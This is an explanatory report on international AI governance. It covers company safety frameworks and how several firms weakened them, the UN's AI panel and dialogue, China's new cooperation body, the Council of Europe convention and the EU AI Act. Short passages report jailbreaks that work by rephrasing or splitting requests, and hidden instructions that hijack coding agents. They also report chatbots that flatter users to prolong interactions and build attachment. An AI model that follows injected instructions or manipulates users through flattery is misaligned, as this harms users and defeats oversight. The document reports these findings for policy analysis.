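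| Meta | Yes | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| NVIDIA | Yes | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D |
| Magic | Yes | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | Yes | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | Yes | 8% | Not graded |
| Mistral AI | No | None | F |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | No | None | D- |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | No | None | Not graded |
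| IBM, Samsung | Apparently not | None | Not graded |

It is unclear whether IBM and Samsung had a framework. Stelling and colleagues put them in neither group, but the count of eight companies without one adds up only if it includes them.

The median score was low, at 18%, but the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. A fairer comparison is with the best practice among AI companies. A company that matched it on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

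The frameworks were strongest on how a company decides whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. They were much weaker on defining how much risk a company would accept in terms an outsider could check. Every company scored below 25% for this, and many relied on words like "severe". That undermines the main promise made at Seoul, because nobody can show that a company has exceeded a limit it has not clearly defined. All 12 also scored zero for committing to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

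Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits. They read companies' documents without examining their practices, so a careful company with a brief document would score badly. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind ahead.

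There is less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that outsiders often cannot tell, and recommends independent reviews. Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews, but Anthropic's would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the results were good enough. At least one company, xAI, clearly broke a written commitment. It had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that normally reports them.

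### How companies weakened their promises

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 had contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. A month after its release, xAI published the final framework, and the thresholds were gone. Stelling and colleagues found other changes between the two versions. In the draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" about certain dangers. In the final version it dropped the first commitment and changed the second to "may notify".

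Google DeepMind also loosened its framework in 2025. Its threshold for models that speed up AI research used to include a number, such as doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024, but now refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company also allowed itself to justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little risk compared with what competitors already offer. If every developer reasons this way, each can go slightly further than the last, and overall risk rises without anyone choosing it, even though each release may add little.

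In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. Unlike the other two companies, it published a long explanation, which met the condition the signatories had set at Seoul for changing their approach. The removal is harder to reconcile with their promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high, because that promise had no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a pause by one careful company achieves little if less careful ones carry on. That argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in May 2024, when Anthropic signed.

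The most recent assessment, by the Future of Life Institute, suggests that these were not isolated cases. The institute collected evidence on nine companies, including seven Seoul signatories, up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in six areas using 37 indicators. The assessment found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, four companies' grades had fallen and only Meta's had risen. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, although DeepSeek had never signed the Seoul commitments.

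The grades warrant some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers could also choose how much weight to give each indicator. Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can add safeguards to suit their needs. The finding on pause pledges depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy.

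The frameworks have probably affected some releases. In 2025, several developers added extra safeguards against biological misuse to new models, which is the kind of response the Seoul text calls for. The companies could still sell those models, so this was a much easier test of their pledges than abandoning a model they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

### The International AI Safety Report

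Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a "State of the Science" report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A draft was released at the Seoul summit, followed by the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

A team of more than 30 people writes the report. They first send early drafts to specialists in each subject, then send a combined draft to a panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, a set of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers consider the comments and use those they find appropriate, and Bengio has final responsibility. Governments can comment through their nominees but cannot veto any of the text. The writers make no policy recommendations.

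This arrangement makes the report more independent than a text that diplomats negotiate line by line, but it commits governments to less, since no minister has to accept the conclusions. China, India and the EU are listed among those who nominated panel members. The United States is not, although many of the writers and advisers work at American universities. The UK institute provides part of the secretariat. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 draft, which helps catch technical errors but also lets the companies comment on how others describe their products.

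The 2026 edition reports ample evidence of AI-enabled scams, blackmail and sexual deepfakes, but little systematic data on how common or damaging they are. In experiments, AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but the use of AI for manipulation in the real world is not widespread. Some early studies suggest that relying on AI tools weakens critical thinking. A small share of companion app users show signs of increasing loneliness. AI has had no visible effect on total employment, though demand for early-career workers has fallen in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

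Tricking a model into producing harmful material has become harder, but users can still sometimes do it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Bengio and colleagues recommend several layers of safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. In the voice-cloning case, a developer that also blocked suspicious accounts could still stop the fraud if a consent check failed. Layers help less with open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

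Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. This is a problem for the Seoul commitments, because a company that relies on such tests may wrongly believe that a model is below its threshold.

The report goes out of date quickly. According to the 2026 edition, published in February, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By July, the best US models were completing most steps of a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours. The two figures measure different things, but a minister who relied on the report that summer would have badly underestimated the models on sale.

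### Did the summits lead to law, or let companies write their own rules?

The case for the summits is that they made writing a framework, already the practice of three companies, something expected of all. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so it could have prompted at most nine of the 12. But those nine, from companies in several countries, made it difficult to argue that writing one was impractical. The EU and California now require frameworks from certain developers. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, similarly hoped that the New Delhi promises would start a process leading to binding agreements.

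On the other view, lawmakers adopted a format that the companies had designed, along with its weaknesses. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a company that writes "we will notify the authorities" takes on a legal risk that a company writing "we may notify" largely avoids. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, though there is no proof that it explains any particular change of wording.

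The record since Seoul suggests that the promises mattered mostly where a law followed. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, though some also weakened their pledges to pause. Z.ai still had no published framework well over a year after the Paris deadline, and the only consequence was a lower grade from a nonprofit.

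Laws that require a framework do not by themselves set a limit on acceptable danger. As long as each company sets its own limit, it can obey its own rules and still release a model that most governments would consider too dangerous. The ministers at Seoul had recognised this and given themselves less than nine months to agree on a limit.

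## What can the new UN bodies and China's cooperation organisation do?

In August 2025 the United Nations set up a panel of 40 experts that summarises AI research for governments, and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China has since led the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is outside the UN and, according to Chinese officials, has 38 founding members. None of the three can demand information from a company or order it to change a product, but they are open to the many governments that have no seat in the OECD, the G7 or the network of testing institutes.

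### From a first resolution to two new bodies

The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and no country asked for a vote. That July the Assembly adopted another, drafted by China, on helping developing countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure. The first resolution was mainly about safety and the second about access, and the two subjects have competed for attention in the UN's work since.

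António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had appointed an advisory body of outside experts. *Governing AI for Humanity*, their September 2024 report, found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven leading AI governance efforts outside the UN. Their recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund. They did not recommend an agency that could inspect companies and enforce rules, although they thought governments might need one if the risks grew.

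| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | First Assembly resolution on AI | Encourages governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and narrow digital divides |
| September 2024 | Advisory body's report | Recommends the panel and the dialogue |
| 22 September 2024 | Global Digital Compact, annexed to the UN's Pact for the Future | Governments decide to create both |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | Creates both and sets their rules |
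| 12 February 2026 | Assembly vote | Appoints the panel's 40 members |

Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The Assembly can decide the UN's own affairs, so it had the authority to create a panel and choose its members, but it could not oblige governments to follow the panel's findings or companies to give the panel data. The UN Security Council can impose duties on all member states, but the United States and China are among the five countries that can veto its decisions.

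### How the panel works

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, sets the rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The secretary-general invites applications and recommends 40 people to the Assembly, which appoints them for three years. He must balance regions, genders and levels of technological development, and consider governments' nominees. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible. For the first panel, Secretary-General Guterres chose from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026).

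Members of the UN's AI panel serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term, but disclosing a conflict does not disqualify them. Four of the 40 members have their main job at a large US technology company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

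The panel's task is to summarise existing research in an annual report, with shorter briefs on particular subjects. It does not test models and has no right to see companies' data. Its mandate excludes military AI. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so in the cloned-voice case it could describe how well consent checks prevent fraud but could not tell governments to require them.

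This limit is hard to keep to. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise its evidence. Yet the panel's first report contains the sentence "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which reads as advice.

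Funding is another possible source of pressure on the panel. The Assembly told the secretary-general to support it from existing resources and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. The first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a US philanthropic organisation. Publishing the names helps outsiders look for undue influence, but a panel that relies on donors still has to worry about keeping them.

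The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's best-known scientific body, gives governments a much larger role than the AI panel does. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and a full cycle of reports takes six to seven years, which would be far too slow for AI. The AI panel published its first report less than four months after its first meeting, and no government had to approve it. But governments can more easily disown findings they had no part in.

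Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, had negotiated at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any such channel. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that left open how the panel would set its own procedures. Oweke says governments also wanted the secretariat to draw on experts from across the UN rather than be run by the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, though the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on substance.

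### The vote on its members

According to the UN General Assembly's record, no country called for a vote on the resolution that created the panel. But when the Assembly considered the appointment of its members in February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote and voted against the list. Its representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

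The General Assembly approved the list of panel members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

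The American objection is odd in one respect, since the panel cannot regulate anything. The panel still has two members from the United States, the same number as from China. But the objection matters because American companies build most of the leading models. The panel depends on what they choose to publish, and they have less reason to help a body that their government opposes.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative described the expert as closely linked to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank, and saw a potential conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject one without rejecting or abstaining on them all. Britain voted in favour but urged members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted the panel to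 treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

### What the first report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The panel's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report covers a much wider range of harms than the Bletchley declaration, including several that mainly affect poorer countries.

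| Subject | Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes of children | People manipulated images of 1.2 million children | Estimate for 11 countries in the global South |
| Chatbots and mental health | Harmful replies in 9% of interactions | Studies; claims about deaths come partly from lawsuits |
| Hijacking of coding agents | Hidden instructions worked in up to 84% of attempts | Attacks on widely used products |
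| Political persuasion | One model shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points | Laboratory experiment |
| Jobs | About a 15% relative fall for young US workers in exposed occupations, but almost no effect in Denmark | Employment data from two countries |
| Translation | "Intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia | Recorded translation errors |

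The translation error shows why a broad membership is useful. Hardly anyone at a testing institute in London or Washington would notice it, but it could kill a patient at a clinic that relied on the software. The panel also found that models produce unsafe replies more readily in languages with little training data, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. Its example is fraud through mobile payments in East Africa, which Kenyan researchers had already included in a joint test.

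The panel reports that developers largely design the tests of their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. It argues that without independent assessment like that in medicine and aviation, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Companies that keep their models' weights private have the greatest ability to limit misuse, though the panel still judges it insufficient, while companies that publish the weights have almost none.

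The panel found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, but little evidence of how well they work. Some have no way of measuring their effects, and others measure only inputs such as spending or training courses. The OECD's 2024 review of its AI Principles had the same weakness.

The panel's members reviewed other people's research but did not repeat the studies or inspect any models. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the secretariat, therefore overstated their work when he called the report's findings "independently verified" in a press release (United Nations, 2026).

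### How sure is the panel of its findings?

The panel has no formal scale for grading evidence. The UN's climate reports use defined terms for their main findings, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. Readers of the AI report have to judge from the wording and the references whether a claim comes from one experiment or a large body of research. The members broadly agree with the text, but none has to endorse every point, and the panel does not record who disagreed about what.

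It does list areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and on productivity across whole economies, the harm it does to the environment, and how much AI would help someone outside a government make biological or chemical weapons. The list is useful to a minister who hears confident forecasts about any of these.

Elsewhere the lack of a scale leads to inconsistent claims. The panel refers in one passage to "documented cases" of deepfakes heavily influencing elections, but later acknowledges, more carefully, that experts disagree about whether AI interfered in such cases at all. The later passage is closer to the evidence from Slovakia's 2023 election. Similarly, the panel states in one place that 99% of deepfake videos target girls and women, and in another makes the narrower claim that women are the vast majority of targets in deepfake pornography.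 A government official who copied the stronger version of either claim would overstate what the panel could defend.

Such slips are forgivable in a report that 40 people wrote in about three months, mostly through video meetings. The panel calls the report preliminary and plans a fuller one for 2027. A scale with three or four levels of confidence would take little time to add and make the next report much easier to use.

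### Does the panel's definition hide human responsibility?

The panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that this leaves out the people who build them. He traces the omission through successive official definitions. In 2019 the OECD referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed" to operate with some autonomy, but it dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's lawmakers put "designed" back. The panel removed it again and left out objectives altogether.

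Salvaggio argues that a policymaker who starts from this definition will ask what the machine might do and overlook who made it do so. He connects the wording to the views of Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two co-chairs, who warns that AI may behave in ways its designers do not expect. Salvaggio thinks such warnings serve the industry by advertising how powerful its products are.

The panel's discussion of flattering chatbots gives him some support. The panel says the chatbots developed exaggerated flattery "to prolong interactions and create emotional attachment", which implies that they intended to do so. But developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A parent suing over a child's death would want to know who chose that training method, who tested the result and who decided to release it.

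But the panel is less evasive in the rest of the report than in its definition. It names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm from AI persuasion, as Salvaggio acknowledges, and points out that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release. The definition also has no legal effect. It would become a problem if lawmakers copied it, as they copied the OECD's, and courts then had to decide whether a company was responsible for a system that the law described as acting by itself. The panel could prevent this by restoring a few words about the people who design and deploy AI.

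### What happened in Geneva

The Global Dialogue began with a launch meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, chaired by the president of the General Assembly (Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*). Delegations from 163 countries attended the first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN co-chaired the session, because each session needs one chair from a developing country and one from a developed country.

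Governments, companies, charities and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments gave priority to building capacity and most other groups to safety, according to Tanner and colleagues. This difference is understandable, because a government with no AI industry and too few computers has more immediate worries than the behaviour of a frontier model. But if such governments focus only on access to AI, they may have little say over the safeguards in the products they get.

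IISD reported that Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities. He also proposed a pledge on child safety, wanted all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030, and renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which are outside the Dialogue's mandate. The United States took part at working level despite its vote in February. A White House adviser spoke in favour of AI adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty.

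The meeting did not produce a treaty or a negotiated declaration. Its main product was a summary that the two chairs wrote and published in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI has great promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit.
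- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments, if any, would disagree with these. The chairs also noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, which are most of what governments would have to settle before they could act together. Civil society groups welcomed the meeting as a beginning but asked for a more inclusive and effective second session, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion in which some participants found the Geneva talks abstract, while others saw them as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global AI governance.

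The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, set up the AI for Good Global Commission, which first met in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, heads of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Company executives serve on it alongside heads of state, an arrangement the scientific panel was designed to avoid.

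### What New York has to settle

The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because, under resolution 79/325, they must hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". A summary in the chairs' own words will not be enough.

Governments will bring these understandings to a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends that the chairs use the panel's work to guide the talks. This would give governments something more specific to discuss than the four points from Geneva. For example, they might agree that developers should report serious incidents in a common form, or that national institutes should test safeguards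 in more languages. Such an agreement wouldn't be binding, but governments could later be asked what they had done to carry it out.

The Assembly may also decide at the September review whether to continue the bodies' mandates. The resolution provides for a Dialogue every year, alternating between Geneva and New York, but the Assembly could end or change it at the review. The panel members' terms run until February 2029. The panel had begun to publish briefs by November 2026. By the review, it should have published its first full annual report and several briefs, including planned ones on child safety and whether governance instruments work.

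### UNESCO's older recommendation

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, had set standards for AI before generative AI became widespread. Its member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. Like the OECD Principles, it is soft law and covers human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. It is more definite on a few points, including that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It also covers culture, education, gender and the environment in more detail.

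In 2023, UNESCO introduced a readiness assessment to help governments apply the text. A national team answers a long set of questions about the country's laws, society, economy, education and technical infrastructure, and consults officials and outside groups. It then publishes a report with recommendations. The report might show that a country has a data protection law but no regulator with the staff to enforce it.

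The assessment is probably more useful than general principles to a government starting from little. But it examines the country, not the AI products sold there, and a government can ignore the recommendations. UNESCO will also have less influence on the United States, where most leading developers are based, because the country announced in July 2025 that it would leave the agency at the end of 2026.

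### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI on 26 July 2025, at the opening of the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. He wanted countries to work together so that AI would benefit everyone, according to *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), a Shanghai government release carried by PR Newswire. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea later that year at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies.

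Twenty-nine countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, less than a year after it was proposed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that will follow the purposes of the UN Charter. Unlike the UN bodies, it exists under a treaty among its members, so it doesn't need the General Assembly's approval and can't be closed by it.

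The cooperation organisation's stated purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds wider access to AI technologies and services. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the plan as an answer to calls from the global South to close the digital divide. None of these descriptions mentions a power to inspect a model, investigate a company or penalise a member.

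The first 29 signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela (The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). On 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun put the number of founding members at 38, the financial news outlet Yicai (2026) reported. That is one more than the combined total of 37, perhaps because the first 29 did not include China.

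China's legislature voted to ratify the signed agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement* (2026). China was the first country to do so, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Guo promised to get the organisation running and to focus on practical cooperation and training for countries in the global South. By early November, the organisation had members, a headquarters city and one ratification, but no published results by which to judge it.

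Supporters see the organisation as an alternative to American policy. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, an analysis on the site policycn.com, contrasts a Chinese path based on open-source models and inclusive development with an American one based on export controls. The description of the Chinese path is partly true. Chinese developers publish the weights of some of the best models, which a university in Tanzania can download and adapt without anyone's permission. A body that helped with computing power and training could make those models far more useful there.

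Tanner and colleagues are more sceptical, and see the organisation as part of an ambition to build alternative institutions for AI governance. Their concern is reasonable, because China proposed the organisation, hosts it and was the first to ratify its treaty. Members would need to know about weaknesses in the Chinese models they may adopt, such as how easily attackers could hijack DeepSeek's models. It is uncertain whether an organisation in Shanghai would publish such a finding about a Chinese company. The US centre has likewise published little about American models.

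Neither interpretation fits all the members. Kazakhstan signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies of computer chips and minerals. Brazil adheres to the OECD AI Principles. Guterres attended the signing, so the UN's leadership did not treat the organisation as a rival. For many governments, joining is probably an easy way to get training, computing power and a chance to be heard, and they can accept the same things from the United States. They would have to choose only if one side made its help conditional on staying away from the other.

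## Which international rules on AI are legally binding, and who enforces them?

The EU's AI Act is the main set of binding international rules for generative AI. It allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, but by autumn 2026 only the EU had ratified it, and it needs four more ratifications to enter into force. Three US states have also turned some of the voluntary promises made by AI companies into legal duties.

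### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

The convention places its duties on governments, not on companies. It covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, and countries outside Europe can join, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). A government that joins must ensure that the use of AI respects human dignity, equality, privacy and democratic processes. It must require people to assess and address the risks of AI systems, and must consider whether to suspend or ban uses that conflict with human rights. It must also set transparency rules, including for identifying AI-generated content. Each government chooses how to meet these duties, and might pass a new law or rely on existing ones.

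The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a government must address the risks either by applying the convention's principles and duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations. The EU will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act. Norway will also apply it to them but names no law. Ukraine chose other measures without describing them. A government that makes the same choice as Ukraine could pass a strict statute or rely on a voluntary code, and the convention has no test for whether either is enough.

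The convention has large exemptions. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still comply with international law. It does not cover national defence at all. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could therefore ratify the convention without taking on a duty to examine most unreleased frontier models.

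### Why it is not yet in force

Twenty countries and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention by September 2026, according to the Council's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The signatories include Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database listed no other ratification in late October.

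The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably come from the 15 members outside the EU that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Once the last required ratification arrives, three months must pass, and the convention then enters into force on the first day of the next month. If that ratification arrived in mid-January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

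From then on, the governments that have ratified the convention will meet as a Conference of the Parties. Each must report within two years of joining, and at intervals after that, on what it has done. The conference can discuss how to interpret the convention, propose amendments, hold public hearings and help members settle disputes. It has no inspectors and can't fine anyone.

Suppose Norway has ratified, the convention is in force, and a Norwegian welfare office uses an AI system that wrongly stops a woman's disability payments. Norway would have to make sure she could get enough information to contest the decision and could complain to an authority able to deal with it. If Norway failed to do this, she could raise the failure in a Norwegian court, though how far that helped her would depend on Norwegian law. She could not sue the system's developer under the convention or complain to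 the conference. She also could not take Norway to the European Court of Human Rights for breaking the AI convention, because that court applies an older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. If Norway's handling of her case also broke the older treaty, she could go to that court after trying the Norwegian courts.

The man who lost €5,000 to a cloned voice would be in a weaker position, because the convention provides remedies for human rights violations and a court might well regard his case as ordinary fraud.

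### What the EU demands of model developers

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties and enforcement powers began later. In July 2026 the EU postponed some of them through amendments known as the AI Omnibus.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; rules on labelling AI content |
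| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual content without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement against general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws regulate |

The Commission's guidelines classify a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence can skip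 most of the documentation, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if it is capable enough. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks. This list is longer than the ones most companies drew up for themselves after the Seoul summit. It does not include fraud against individuals,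 though a developer might have to consider fraud on a very large scale as a form of manipulation.

A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how companies can meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply. Google and OpenAI agreed to sign and Meta refused, arguing that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. Signing has a practical benefit because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

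The code is also more exact than the Act about incidents. The Act tells developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Signatories of the code's safety chapter have these deadlines for a first report, counted from when they learn that their model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
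- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that deals with general-purpose models, and sometimes to national authorities. They are not public, so they will not fill the gaps in the OECD's incident monitor unless the AI Office passes some of the information on.

### Labels for generated content

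Since 2 August 2026, companies that offer chatbots in the EU have had to tell people they are dealing with AI. People and organisations that publish deepfakes in the course of their work must label them. Developers must also put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, sound and video. Nobody has to label content made before that date, according to Reed Smith (2026), a law firm. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reported that systems already on sale had until 2 December to comply.

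In the cloned-voice case, the fraudster will ignore any legal duty to disclose that the call is fake. The Act requires the app company to mark the audio, but it does not require phone companies to check for the mark. It also gives the victim no compensation. He could report the app company to a national authority, which could fine the company if it left out the mark.

The case would go to a national authority because different companies trained the model and made the app. The AI Office handles labelling cases itself when the same company made both, or when the AI is part of a very large online platform or search engine. This division is sensible because one office in Brussels can't supervise every app, but it leaves much of the work to national authorities. The European Commission has warned that enforcement depends on governments appointing these authorities and giving them enough resources.

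The bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 are the EU's most direct response to the sexual deepfakes that Grok produced, and their enforcement is divided in the same way. The AI Office would be responsible for Grok, because xAI makes both the chatbot and the model behind it. That includes the standalone version, which Ofcom could not investigate under British law in February. Breaking bans like these carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

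### What the AI Office can order

The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, and ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine developers that refuse. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The UK has so far only proposed similar powers.

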